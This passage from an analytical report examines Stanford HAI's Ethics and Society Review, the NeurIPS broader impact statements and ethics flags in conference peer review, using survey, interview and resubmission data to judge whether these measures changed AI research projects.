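The review, which Bernstein called a "gate to funding", is compulsory only in that researchers have to take part. The panel can recommend refusal as a last resort, but HAI insisted on keeping the final decision. Stanford HAI's *2024 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* (2024) lists the panel's recommendations among its selection criteria. Margaret Levi, a political scientist and another founder, said in Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI’s Negative Impact* (2021) that the panel raises questions but "the decisions are ultimately up to the individual researcher".

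### Forty-one proposals and no refusals

*Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes the panel's first year. The panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked all six of the large teams and ten of the seed teams to respond to its concerns, and three of the seed teams went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported every project, although at least one member had wanted to veto several.

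The lack of refusals does not prove that the panel was weak. Its stated aim was to find reasonable ways of reducing risk, and some applicants said they had chosen the programme because of the review. A researcher with a more alarming project could have applied elsewhere. Bernstein and colleagues cite this option in response to the worry that the review threatens academic freedom, but the option also limits what a refusal could achieve.

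The panel was better at finding problems than at solving them. In 26 of the 35 seed projects, its members raised a risk the applicants had not mentioned, most often harm to a particular group, such as poorer people whom a technology might exclude. They offered specific ways to reduce a risk in only six cases and suggested a collaborator in two. One medical researcher complained that the panel had not helped the team judge how serious a concern was or whether the benefits outweighed it.

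Many applicants also misunderstood the question. Fourteen of the 35 statements discussed matters that an IRB would handle anyway, such as participants' consent. Panel members sometimes asked about these matters too. One engineer who had to revise a statement found the two reviews so similar that the second felt like "busy work".

### The stress sensor

One of the seed grants went to researchers in medicine and electrical engineering who wanted to measure people's stress at work with non-invasive sensors. In their statement, they acknowledged that repressive governments and oppressive employers might use the technology to watch and harm people. They proposed no principle or design feature to prevent this, and said only that they would take users' privacy and control seriously.

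The panel asked which features of the design would address the risk. One member referred the team to earlier work on giving participants their own stress results. The researchers met the chair responsible for their proposal, then sent a written response about how they would protect the data. The response did not address what might happen once a company began selling the technology. The team then promised that every paper from the project would explain the privacy-preserving parts of the design and why they mattered. The panel decided that this promise and the conversations were appropriate to the level of risk, and recommended the grant.

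The exchange seems to have changed very little about what the finished system could do. The sensors would still measure workers' stress. The data safeguards mainly protect the people in the study. The promise about papers is a change of wording, and an employer who bought the sensors could ignore it. The panel might instead have asked for a device that showed its readings only to the wearer. That would have removed the ability the panel was worried about and counted as a change of project.

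The promise could still do some good, because other groups may copy the design if papers from a leading university present privacy as part of the engineering. But those groups would have to be persuaded, and the panel's evaluation came too early to show whether the researchers kept the promise in their papers.

Another team made commitments that affected its product more directly. Six faculty members had applied for a large grant to build AI tutors, and the panel asked whether schools would use the software to replace teachers. The panel also worried that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged would concentrate on those likely to stay and neglect those at risk of dropping out. The team promised to design the software for use with a teacher in the room and to test it with diverse groups of students. A school could still try to use the software without a teacher.

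The panel was more lenient with a seed project on interpreting satellite and other remote-sensing data for environmental purposes. The applicants recognised that authoritarian states might use their models for surveillance, but argued that such states could already build their own. They also promised to work only on sustainability. Panel members pointed out that the argument rested on an assumption and that naming the danger would not by itself prevent it, but they cleared the project without asking for a reply.

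### What the researchers said

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the seed-grant researchers after the review and received 26 responses from 23 of the 35 projects. The table shows how many respondents agreed at least somewhat that the review had influenced the design of their research.

| Respondents | Answers | Said it influenced the design |
|---|---|---|
| Asked to revise | 6 | 4 (67%) |
| Not asked to revise | 20 | 11 (55%) |
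| All | 26 | 15 (58%) |

The journal version, *Ethics and society review*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37 to 77% for the overall figure, so the true share could be well under half or more than three quarters, even if the respondents were typical. The 67% figure is even less reliable because only six people in the revising group answered. The Stanford Daily attributed it to the 16 projects that had to revise, but the survey left out the six large grants.

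The difference between the two groups is small. Most respondents had only written a statement and read the panel's comments, yet more than half reported an influence. Writing for a critical reader may have been enough to influence them. One engineer described a team spending two hours thinking up bad uses for its technology because "we don't want to be embarrassed". Alternatively, people who had just received a grant may have found it easy to agree with a vague and flattering survey item.

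The interviews give a better idea of the review's influence. Researchers from outside the panel and the funding programme interviewed 16 grant holders from 15 projects between December 2020 and February 2021.

- Four could name something concrete they had changed, and two of these described significant changes.
- Six could not name a change because their projects had barely begun, but expected the review to shape them.
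- Five said the review had changed nothing in the design.
- One might have made a change, but the panel's concerns were about data collection and the team had already collected its data.

Only a quarter of the interviewees could name a change. Adding the six who expected one brings the share to 63%, close to the survey's 58%, so the survey figure probably includes many people who felt the review had influenced them but could not yet point to a result. The interviewee who already had the data shows that review before funding is not always early, since researchers often apply for money to continue work they have started.

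One of the two significant changes was to a project's guiding question. The researcher, an engineer, said that the panel's strong reaction had made the team rethink its work and that it "might flip our whole research approach to being about privacy". This is the study's clearest sign that a project changed, although the researcher was still describing a possibility and the team did not yet have answers. Other changes included how a team worked with local experts and how a team handled privacy and possible misuse.

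Sarah Billington, a civil engineer, has publicly described her experience of the review. Her team was planning buildings that would sense and adapt to their occupants' feelings. The panel feared that employers would use the sensors to monitor staff. According to Stanford HAI, the team began considering new ways to combine and anonymise the data, and expanded its research into how people want others to use information about them. Reporting only on groups would go further than adding a safeguard, because an employer could no longer use the building to watch one person. The interviews were anonymous, so Billington's project may be one of those already counted.

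Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this evidence. They had no comparison group and did not measure what researchers thought or did before the review, so they cannot tell whether the review changed anybody. The results are self-reported, and some participants had applied because the programme included an ethics review. Those participants may have been readier than most to think about ethics and to praise the process.

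Every respondent was willing to go through the review again, but more than a third of those who had not had to revise would go through it again only if required. Twenty of the 26 thought the panel should have the power to reject proposals. Some engineers were more hesitant in the interviews. One feared that funders would start adding a score for social good to the score for scientific merit, and another thought that ethically troubling technologies needed more research, not less. A medical researcher asked why the panel should have such authority if it would not share the blame when a project it had approved caused harm.

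### After the first year

The review is still running. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* (2026) says that proposals due in August 2026 would undergo both a scientific review and an ethics and society review. The organisers' fullest account of the intervening years is *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* (Waeiss, Huang and colleagues, 2024), written after the US National Science Foundation (NSF) asked how to bring ethical and social considerations into its own reviews. It reports that by November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million, from over 250 researchers.

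According to the submission, which Stanford HAI (2024) published in full, bias came up in 80% of HAI's projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and the worsening of existing inequalities in 60%. The submission has no matching figure for projects that researchers redesigned or dropped. Under the procedure it describes, if no feasible precaution is sufficient, the panel tells the researchers why it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits, then informs the funder. The submission includes no count of these cases. The small first-year study still appears to be the only published attempt to measure the review's effect on research design.

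In one case from the submission, a team wanted to build an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. The examples in the statement form helped the researchers realise that someone could use the algorithm to find poisons. In 2022 another group showed that this danger was realistic by using an AI system for drug discovery to generate more than 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours.

The Stanford team offered to publicise the intended uses of its tool and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted stronger measures. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, concluded that existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the panel for help. Magnus says in Stanford HAI's *Managing Risks in AI-Powered Biomedical Research* (2025) that researchers in this position "had no idea of what to do". He and his colleagues published a framework for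 them in November 2024. It recommends measures such as restricting access to a model, and procedures for stopping a project whose risks exceed its benefits. The panel can now offer applicants more than a warning, which partly addresses the complaints from the first year. The submission does not report what became of the toxicity algorithm.

### Imitators

The founders wanted other universities to copy the review, and in 2021 HAI's associate director, James Landay, expected some version of it to become normal in AI development. Researchers elsewhere have recommended it. *Vulnerability in research ethics*, for instance, cites Stanford's experience to support its recommendation that funders require ethical reflection from proposal to final report. It is much harder to find another university that withholds its own research grants until applicants complete a similar process.

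The workload may be part of the reason. Magnus called scale the biggest challenge, because a faculty panel that can read 40 proposals cannot read 4,000. Bernstein and colleagues thought staff or junior researchers could sort the proposals first and roughly halve the number that professors had to read. A university also needs a grant programme whose leaders are willing to share some influence over its decisions, and HAI was founded partly out of concern for the social effects of AI.

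The University of Oxford considered the same problem but favoured a different solution. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) reports that the university's central research ethics committee began reviewing its procedures in 2023 and held a workshop in March 2024 with AI researchers, ethicists and committee members. The participants agreed that the existing committees were a good basis for overseeing AI research, but suggested giving them a list of specialists to consult and a faster way to reach decisions. Some worried that committees would be too strict with any proposal that mentioned AI.

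The workshop also suggested reviewing projects periodically, because researchers may switch to a different AI technique after a committee has approved their plan. Stanford's organisers had also recognised that a review ending at funding would miss such changes. They planned to ask grant holders for a short update in their annual reports, including whether the project had changed enough to need another conversation.

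## The broader impact statements at NeurIPS 2020

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the world's largest AI conferences, with papers on subjects ranging from mathematical theory to robotics and brain imaging. AI researchers publish much of their most important work at conferences, so acceptance at NeurIPS can help a researcher's career. In 2020 the organisers first required every paper to include a section on the work's consequences for society. Authors submitted more than 9,400 full papers that year, according to the 2021 programme chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (2021). The requirement therefore covered far more projects than the few dozen that Stanford's panel reviewed, but it applied when the work was ready to publish, whereas the panel acted before projects were funded.

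### Peer review as a lever

The idea came from a 2018 blog post by members of the Future of Computing Academy, part of a professional association for computer scientists. In the post, archived as *It's Time to Do Something* (2021), Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues complained that computer scientists advertised the benefits of their research and left out the harms. They compared this to doctors writing about what a treatment cures but not about its side effects.

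They proposed that peer reviewers use their existing power to insist that every paper and grant proposal discuss all reasonable impacts, good and bad, and expect evidence rather than hand-waving. They suggested starting with the news to decide which harms were reasonable to raise. If a relevant harm had received significant media coverage, the paper or proposal should address it.

Hecht and his co-authors wanted franker papers, but they also expected the rule to give researchers a reason "to change the technologies they create". One of their examples was crowdwork, in which companies split a job into small online tasks and often pay very little for each. Ideally, someone inventing a new crowdwork system would design it to counteract low pay. Alternatively, the inventor could leave the system unchanged and name in the paper the laws or other technologies it needed to do more good than harm.

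They did not want conferences to reject a paper for being harmful, even if its authors and reviewers agreed that it would do more harm than good. Instead, they wanted a researcher who kept choosing antisocial projects to have difficulty getting a job or tenure. They also foresaw that some authors would paste the same boilerplate into paper after paper. They discouraged this, but thought even boilerplate would be better than saying nothing.

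### What NeurIPS asked for

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) required a statement of the "potential broader impact" of the work, including its "ethical aspects and future societal consequences". Authors were to discuss both positive and negative outcomes. The statement did not count towards the eight-page limit. The conference's communications chair told VentureBeat that the statements would appear with the published papers (*NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts*).

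Failing to meet the requirement carried almost no penalty. In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2020) said that reviewers would check whether a statement adequately addressed the broader impact, but could not reject a submission solely because of its statement. It did not explain there what would happen if a statement was inadequate. Reviewers could separately flag a paper for an ethics review, and the organisers could reject work on ethical grounds.

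The same page made it easy to write very little. Researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that the discussion was "not applicable", or that their work "does not present any foreseeable societal consequence". Everyone else could fill in a template covering positive impacts, negative impacts and what might happen if the system failed. NeurIPS also referred authors to the 2018 proposal, from which it had adopted the new section but not the demanding reviewer who was supposed to make authors take it seriously.

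### What the authors wrote

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the conference proceedings. Their mean length was 169 words and their median was 138. The example that NeurIPS had given authors was 191 words long. The shortest statements were just "Not applicable".

To find out how many authors had effectively opted out, Ashurst and colleagues counted any statement of more than 60 words as an attempt. They sorted the 361 shorter ones by hand and classified 185 of them, or 10% of all statements, as opt-outs. The table shows how much the opt-out rate varied by subject.

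| Main subject of the paper | Opted out | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimisation | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 10% | 169 |

This pattern is partly due to the rules, since NeurIPS had let theorists opt out. Three quarters of the theory papers still included some discussion, so most authors complied, but complying was easy when 61 words on any theme counted as an attempt. Length is also a poor measure of quality, since a proof about an algorithm's speed may need only two sentences while a face recognition system may need several pages. Papers on computer vision, the field behind the street-camera software imagined earlier, averaged 166 words, slightly below the overall mean.

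Ashurst and colleagues also measured tone by counting synonyms. The statements averaged 4.6 words related to "positive", 3.6 related to "negative", 1.3 related to "strength" and 0.6 related to "limitation". They call the method a crude proxy, because an author can make a positive claim, such as that a technique could help hospitals, without using any of the listed words. The NeurIPS template also contained the words "positive" and "negative", so authors who copied it would have raised both counts.

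A closer reading supports the impression of an imbalance. Nanayakkara and colleagues (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, analysed a sample of 300. As Ashurst and colleagues summarise the results, some researchers left out negative consequences, some declared that there were none, and others mentioned them only briefly. The most common concerns were:

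- bias, in 24% of the statements
- robustness and reliability, in 21%
- privacy, in 19%
- the environment, in 10%
- interpretability, meaning whether people can understand how a system reaches its results, in 10%
- labour, in 6%

Authors seem to have written more readily about harms that call for better safeguards than about harms that cast doubt on the purpose of the work. Bias, unreliability and poor interpretability are faults in a system, and AI researchers can treat them as technical problems to solve in another paper. Job losses from automation, however, can occur even when a system works as intended. Hecht and his co-authors gave job losses as their first example of a harm that reviewers should make authors discuss, yet only about one statement in seventeen mentioned labour.

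Commercial interests might help explain what authors left out. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, warned that companies have reasons to play down risks that threaten their business. About a third of the papers had authors from both universities and companies, and 13% had at least one author from Google. Papers written entirely in industry opted out less often than purely academic ones (7% compared with 11%), although the industry figure represents just eight papers. A company can also comply with the rule by writing about a risk that does not threaten its business.

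### The box-ticking objection

Many researchers suspected that the statements were a formality. In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020), Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault of the Canadian company Element AI reported on 50 responses to their online survey of researchers about the new rule. 74% of the responses came from people who had submitted a paper. Most of these people had spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half had spent less than one. More than 75% believed that nobody had taken the statements into consideration. Almost 90% thought it unclear how reviewers would judge whether a statement was adequate.

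Some of the comments were scathing. One respondent called the requirement "just another exercise in 'doing something'" and predicted that authors would soon borrow from previous years' papers. Another wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others felt unqualified to judge how their work would affect society, or thought it was too far from any application for the question to make sense. Supporters valued the thinking the requirement demanded, and one said it "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research".

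The survey is weak evidence of what NeurIPS authors as a whole thought. Abuhamad and Rheault circulated it through email lists, workplace chat channels and social media, and anyone who saw it could answer. They collected no demographic information and did not check whether their respondents resembled the conference's authors. About 37 of the respondents had submitted papers, at a conference with thousands of papers. Those keenest to respond may have been people angry about the rule or people who already cared about ethics, so the direction of any bias is unknown.

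Still, the respondents' behaviour made sense under the rules. A conference deadline leaves little spare time, and a better statement, unlike a better experiment, probably could not get a paper accepted. Ashurst and colleagues conclude that in many ways the process "incentivised minimal engagement".

Prunkl and colleagues thought that a perfunctory statement could do harm as well as waste time. Readers might assume that someone had checked a technology's risks when the researchers had written the statement without examining them. Researchers might come to see ethics as a box to tick at the end, and resent more serious attempts to involve them in it. British research funders had removed a similar section from their grant applications because they wanted applicants to build impact into the project.

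Defenders of the requirement can fairly point out that it lasted only one year and came with little official guidance. In the survey, 92% of respondents said that examples would have helped them most. If the requirement had continued, later authors would have had nearly 1,900 statements to consult, though the sceptic expected people to copy old ones.

### Can a late statement change anything?

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, had the longest impact statement at the conference, with 4,337 words in 150 sentences, according to Ashurst and colleagues. The statement discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors contributed mainly by analysing these issues. The paper also won one of the conference's best paper awards.

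OpenAI had already built GPT-3 by the time anyone could read the statement. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" describes serious ways in which people might misuse such a system, and presents GPT-3 as a technical achievement. This is not dishonest. Researchers can test a model for bias only once it exists, as Collingridge's dilemma would suggest, and their findings can help others design safeguards. But the example shows that a long and careful account of the dangers is not evidence that anyone reconsidered the project.

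The same difficulty applies to every paper at the conference. Prunkl and colleagues compared the NeurIPS requirement with research ethics boards and grant applications, and noted that authors have finished the research by the time they submit a paper. Writing a statement can still influence what they release with the paper. An author who has just written about misuse might withhold the code or restrict access to a dataset, which would be a change of safeguards. But the call for papers also strongly encouraged authors to share their code and data.

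Asking researchers about risks earlier does not guarantee better answers. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which EPSRC, which funded the SPICE balloon project, required nanoscience researchers to list the possible environmental, health and social risks of their work when they applied for grants. Very few applicants covered environmental effects, none covered future effects on society, and most concentrated on relatively minor matters such as laboratory safety. Applicants later said they felt "out of their depth". Those who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

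Supporters of the statements answer the complaint about timing by saying that the next project matters more than the last one. Researchers who struggle to defend a face-recognition paper in June may remember the experience when they choose a topic in the autumn. Prunkl and colleagues hoped that the requirement could, in time, produce a generation of researchers who had thought about impacts and steered their work towards benefiting society, but they did not test this. Hecht and his co-authors had been counting on much the same effect.

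The reply is plausible, because most researchers write many papers and a yearly rule can become part of their planning. But the rule has this effect only if researchers expect it to last and believe that somebody will care what they write. The survey suggests that most of its respondents did not believe this in 2020, and NeurIPS dropped the separate statement the following year.

There is little direct evidence for the reply. Some of Abuhamad and Rheault's respondents said they valued the reflection, and 16%, or about six people, had looked for outside help. Ashurst and colleagues regard the high participation rate as a sign that the requirement encouraged reflection, but consider one year too short to judge its potential. Neither study followed authors into their next project. The collection of statements also includes only accepted papers, so researchers who gave up an idea because it would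 have been hard to defend don't appear in it.

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review offers a loose comparison. After going through it, a few researchers could name a concrete change to their project. One team spent about as long imagining bad uses for its technology as many NeurIPS authors spent on their statements, but it did so before receiving the money and knew that a panel would read the result. The comparison cannot separate the effect of early timing from that of an attentive reader.

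A better test would track what researchers choose to study before and after a conference introduces such a rule, and compare them with similar researchers who publish elsewhere. An experiment may also be possible, since NeurIPS programme chairs use randomised experiments to assess peer review, according to the conference's handbook for authors and reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026). The chairs could tell a random selection of regular authors, a year in advance, that an expert would question them about the purpose of their next paper.

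### From statement to checklist

In March 2021 the new programme chairs replaced the separate statement with a checklist. Beygelzimer and colleagues said that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it. The checklist covered reproducibility, research ethics and effects on society, and included the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors could answer yes, no or not applicable. The chairs said it was fine to answer "no" in some cases and that reviewers should reward authors for being frank about harm.

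The new arrangement was more demanding in one respect, because it concentrated on negative effects and gave authors no credit for listing benefits. However, *Examining responsibility and deliberation* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) notes that NeurIPS now encouraged a discussion of impacts but no longer required one. The question was about the paper rather than the project, and an author could truthfully answer "yes" after adding a single sentence on misuse.

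The chairs wanted authors to think about responsibility earlier, so they put the checklist in the paper template. Authors therefore face the question on the first day of writing instead of the last evening before the deadline, but the main experiments are often complete before writing begins. The discussion of harm also had to fit within the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine. As Ashurst and colleagues point out, nothing prevented authors from filling the extra page with more results.

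NeurIPS still uses the checklist in 2026. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another leading AI conference, has adopted a requirement very close to the one NeurIPS abandoned. That requirement was in place by the time the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science published *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024). The table compares the rules.

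| | NeurIPS 2020 | NeurIPS 2026 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What authors must include | A statement on positive and negative impacts | A completed checklist | A statement on broader impact, ethics and consequences for society |
| Where a discussion of harm goes | A separate section, outside the page limit | Anywhere in the paper, within the page limit | A separate section, outside the page limit |
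| The least that authors can do | Write "not applicable", if the work is theoretical | Answer "no", which is typically not a reason for rejection | Copy a stock sentence, if the impacts are well established |

ICML gives authors a stock sentence they may use, which says that their work aims to advance machine learning and has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Hecht and his co-authors had expected authors to write boilerplate, but had not expected conferences to provide it. ICML does encourage authors to consider whether they have more to say, and warns that a stock answer will be apparent if someone later flags the paper for ethics review. In its *Research Ethics*, ICML also expects authors whose work carries direct risks to make a reasonable effort to identify those risks and explain their decisions.

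The stock sentence is sensible for the thousands of papers that make small improvements to general methods. Forcing each author to speculate about society would produce more of the fiction that the survey respondent complained about. But the sentence also means that no particular paper has to discuss the consequences of advancing machine learning. Each author can reasonably say that one more small improvement changes little, and then nobody has to ask whether the combined effect of all the improvements will be good.

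NeurIPS's current code of ethics goes further than the checklist on a few subjects. The conference does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. Researchers who hope to publish at NeurIPS can read this rule before they begin, so it could affect their choice of project. It would not affect someone developing a general method of tracking moving objects that an army later used for targeting. The code also strongly discourages, but does not prohibit, work that could be used to deny people privacy. A group planning to identify strangers in street-camera footage would therefore be warned in advance, but reviewers would see the system only after the group had built it.

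## Ethics flags in conference peer review

The broader impact statements relied on authors to point out problems in their own work. An ethics flag lets a peer reviewer point them out instead, and the conference can make publication depend on the authors' response. A flag therefore has more force than a statement, but it comes just as late in a project.

### From a ticked box to a decision

NeurIPS piloted ethics review in 2020 and expanded it the next year. Bengio, Raji and colleagues, in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, describe how it worked:

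1. A reviewer worried about a paper ticked a box on the review form and could name the expertise needed to judge it, such as privacy or discrimination.
2. The organisers normally assigned the paper to two ethics reviewers from a pool of 105.
3. The ethics reviewers commented and recommended changes, and the authors and other reviewers could reply.
4. If the problem was serious, the conference chairs accepted the paper, accepted it on conditions, or rejected it.

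If the group with the street-camera software submitted a paper, the ethics reviewers might ask it to add a paragraph on surveillance, limit who could download the code, or use new training data. The chairs could make any of these changes a condition of acceptance.

Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions in 2021, about 3%. The chairs accepted eight papers subject to ethical conditions, and all eight were eventually published. They rejected one on ethical grounds because its authors could not realistically make the required changes before the final version was due.

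Other conferences have used their powers about as rarely. *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021* (Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky, 2021) gives the figures for NAACL, a leading conference on language processing. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) has published its own figures for 2023.

| Conference | Papers flagged | Accepted on ethical conditions | Refused on ethical grounds |
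|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 265 | 8 | 1 |
| NAACL 2021 | about 150 | 7 | 1 of those 7 |
| ICLR 2023 | 190 | 5 | None reported |

NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* reports that most of the conditions included a request for authors to clarify how they had treated human participants and what their review boards had approved. Such a request may improve the record of a study's safeguards without changing the study.

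The organisers did not intend to reject many papers. Bengio and colleagues called the NeurIPS reviews "educational, not prohibitive". NeurIPS (2026) still describes ethics review as advisory and reserves rejection for gross violations of its code. It adds that past rejections came with guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

Whether a paper is flagged depends heavily on who reads it. In 2021 NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees. One flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. The ethics reviewers disagreed too. When two of them read the same paper, both found no ethical issue in about 35% of cases, and they were split in another 26%. Some reviewers had flagged papers because the results were badly presented. Others had missed real problems, and late in the process the chairs had to search by keyword for papers that dealt with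 surveillance or used datasets their creators had withdrawn.

The problem continued in 2022. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that 103 of 419 flagged main-track papers had no apparent ethical issue, and that more than 112 were flagged without explanation. For papers on language processing, ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* now require reviewers to justify each flag, and warn that too many flags could delay valuable research.

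### What ethics reviewers ask for

*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, by Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, is the most detailed study of the 2021 reviews. They first looked at how authors discussed harm under the new checklist. About a third of the accepted papers had such a discussion, and Liu and colleagues read a random sample of 231. Authors proposed a way to reduce a harm in 26 of these and had already put one into practice in five. Many authors left the problem to users, to their subfield or to future research.

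Liu and colleagues then read all 96 public ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers. Reviewers asked authors to add something, usually documentation or discussion, in 64 of the reviews, and to remove something in only six. They asked authors to identify or discuss a problem in 49 reviews, and to do something about it in 26. One reviewer told authors that they did not have to "fix" two ethical concerns but should say how these affected the value of their model.

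A few requests went further. One reviewer wanted the authors to drop experiments that predicted whether people were attractive. Another objected to a paper's use of a dataset of 80 million small images that its creators had retracted. That paper's authors agreed to replace the dataset, explaining that they had used it "simply because" an earlier paper had. Replacing the data changed the research, though the paper's purpose stayed the same.

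Some ethics reviewers decided that a problem was too general to hold against one paper. One reviewer accepted that people could misuse a paper's work on image generation, but said the same was true of the whole technique and that this "does not preclude acceptance". The decision was fair to the paper's authors but, like ICML's stock sentence, it left nobody to question the technique as a whole.

Authors answered 56 of the 96 reviews and, when a review they answered made suggestions, always agreed to at least some of them. The conference checked that they had made the agreed changes only when acceptance was conditional. Nearly all the papers studied had been accepted. NeurIPS did not publish the ethics reviews of another 215 papers it had rejected, so Liu and colleagues could not study how their authors responded.

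### Following rejected papers to their next version

ICLR publishes every submission and its reviews, even if it rejects the paper. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, used these records to find out what authors did about an ethics flag once reviewers no longer had influence over them.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Submissions to ICLR, 2021 to 2026 | 47,893 |
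| Flagged submissions | 2,498 |
| Flagged submissions that ICLR rejected or the authors withdrew | 1,857 |
| Submissions with a likely later version | 601 |
| Later versions confirmed by reading both papers | 446 |

Authors often change a paper's title, abstract or even list of authors before resubmitting it, so Nishi and colleagues searched an index of scholarly works for similar titles, surnames and key terms, then read each likely pair. For every confirmed pair, they found the concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. If a reviewer had worried about privacy, for instance, they could check whether the authors had since removed people's names or restricted access to the data.

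| Change related to the flagged concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None observable | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as a fuller discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent, oversight or access to data | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as data, models or tests | 5 | 1% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |

In 83% of cases, the authors left the methods and procedures in question as they were. In the other 76 cases (17%), they made changes such as adding safety tests, obtaining consent or a review board's approval, removing identifying details, or changing how they released their data. Nearly all of these are changes to safeguards. There is no separate category for a change of project, and none of the examples that Nishi and colleagues give is clearly one.

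### Concessions that did not last

To learn why so little changed, Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often replied at length to the ethical criticism and partly accepted it, but the concessions were missing from later versions.

The timing suggests a motive. During ICLR's discussion period, authors answer their reviewers, who can then change their scores, and ICLR's 2026 guide tells reviewers to stay open to doing so. Once the conference has rejected the paper, those reviewers no longer affect its chances, and the next conference will appoint new ones. New reviewers seldom repeat a flag, as NeurIPS's two committees showed in 2021. Acceptance is also unpredictable. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) found that the two committees disagreed on 23% of papers, and that about half of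 the accepted list would change if the process were run again. Authors may reasonably prefer to resubmit before spending months on new data.

This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Nishi and colleagues chose the 25 histories to cover different situations and do not say how many contained a dropped concession. Usually only one of a paper's three to five reviewers had mentioned ethics. In at least one case that reviewer gave the paper a 6, while the others gave it 4 or 5 for technical reasons, so its authors had little to gain by conceding on ethics. Other authors may have made a polite promise and forgotten it, or later decided that the reviewer was wrong.

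Nishi and colleagues also invited 25 researchers to an interview, and three accepted.

- The first described the new version as "mostly similar", with another table and more metrics, and said that peer reviews were "mostly to filter out papers".
- The second accepted several criticisms as "fair points" but called the main one "really about my presentation". The team cut out the part that reviewers had concentrated on, rewrote the introduction for computer scientists and recruited 5,000 people to label data again.
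- The third rewrote the abstract and introduction, left the methods and results almost untouched, and compared review to a "coin flip".

All three interviewees distinguished between getting a paper published and deciding what to study. The second interviewee's team did a great deal of new work, so even someone who regards review as "an editorial process" may change more than the prose. That researcher also complained that reviewers had "so much power shaping what stories get seen". Reviewers can remove a topic from a paper without persuading its authors that the topic was a problem. Because the interviews covered only three volunteers, they cannot establish how common these attitudes are.

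### How much the 17% can prove

The biggest gap in the study is the 1,411 rejected or withdrawn papers for which Nishi and colleagues confirmed no later version. Some were probably still on their way to publication, since the number of flagged submissions had risen from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Others may have been dropped because of weak results. But Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that some authors may have abandoned a project because of the flag. Others may have changed theirs so much in response that a search for similar titles and abstracts could not find it. The method is therefore most likely to miss the largest effects. If the flag led authors to drop or redirect one in twenty of the missing papers, that would add about 70 cases to the 76 observed.

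The study also excludes the 641 flagged papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn. Chairs have the most influence over authors through conditional acceptance, which applies only to papers they want to publish. In 2023, ICLR also prioritized papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10 for ethics review, so many of the rejected papers had probably received a flag and comment from one reviewer without reaching an ethics specialist. The 17% figure therefore better reflects the effect of a flag alone than that of a full ethics review.

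Some of the flags will have been mistaken. Six of the 25 histories concerned practices the authors already had in place. If two ethics reviewers would have dismissed 35% of ICLR's flags, as happened at NeurIPS in 2021, about 290 of the 446 papers were flagged for good reason. Even if all 76 substantive changes came from those papers, the share with substantive changes would rise only to about 26%. Some reviewers may also have wanted only added text, as was often the case in the reviews that Liu and colleagues read, so some of the 153 changes of wording may have fully met the request.

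Other weaknesses suggest that the effect of flags is smaller than 17%. A change that follows a flag may have another cause, since authors add tests and tidy up their data between submissions anyway, and technical reviewers ask for many of the same things. Nishi and colleagues did not examine rejected papers without flags, so they cannot say how many of those improved just as much. ICLR's public records would allow such a comparison, ideally between papers on similar subjects with similar scores.

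The study shows that authors who continue with a flagged project usually do not change the criticised methods, but it cannot measure how often a flag, or the fear of one, ends a project.

### Why computer scientists rarely look ahead

For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American research universities whose applied work could reach the public. None of them had routinely considered a project's unintended consequences before being required to, though all thought it important to do so.

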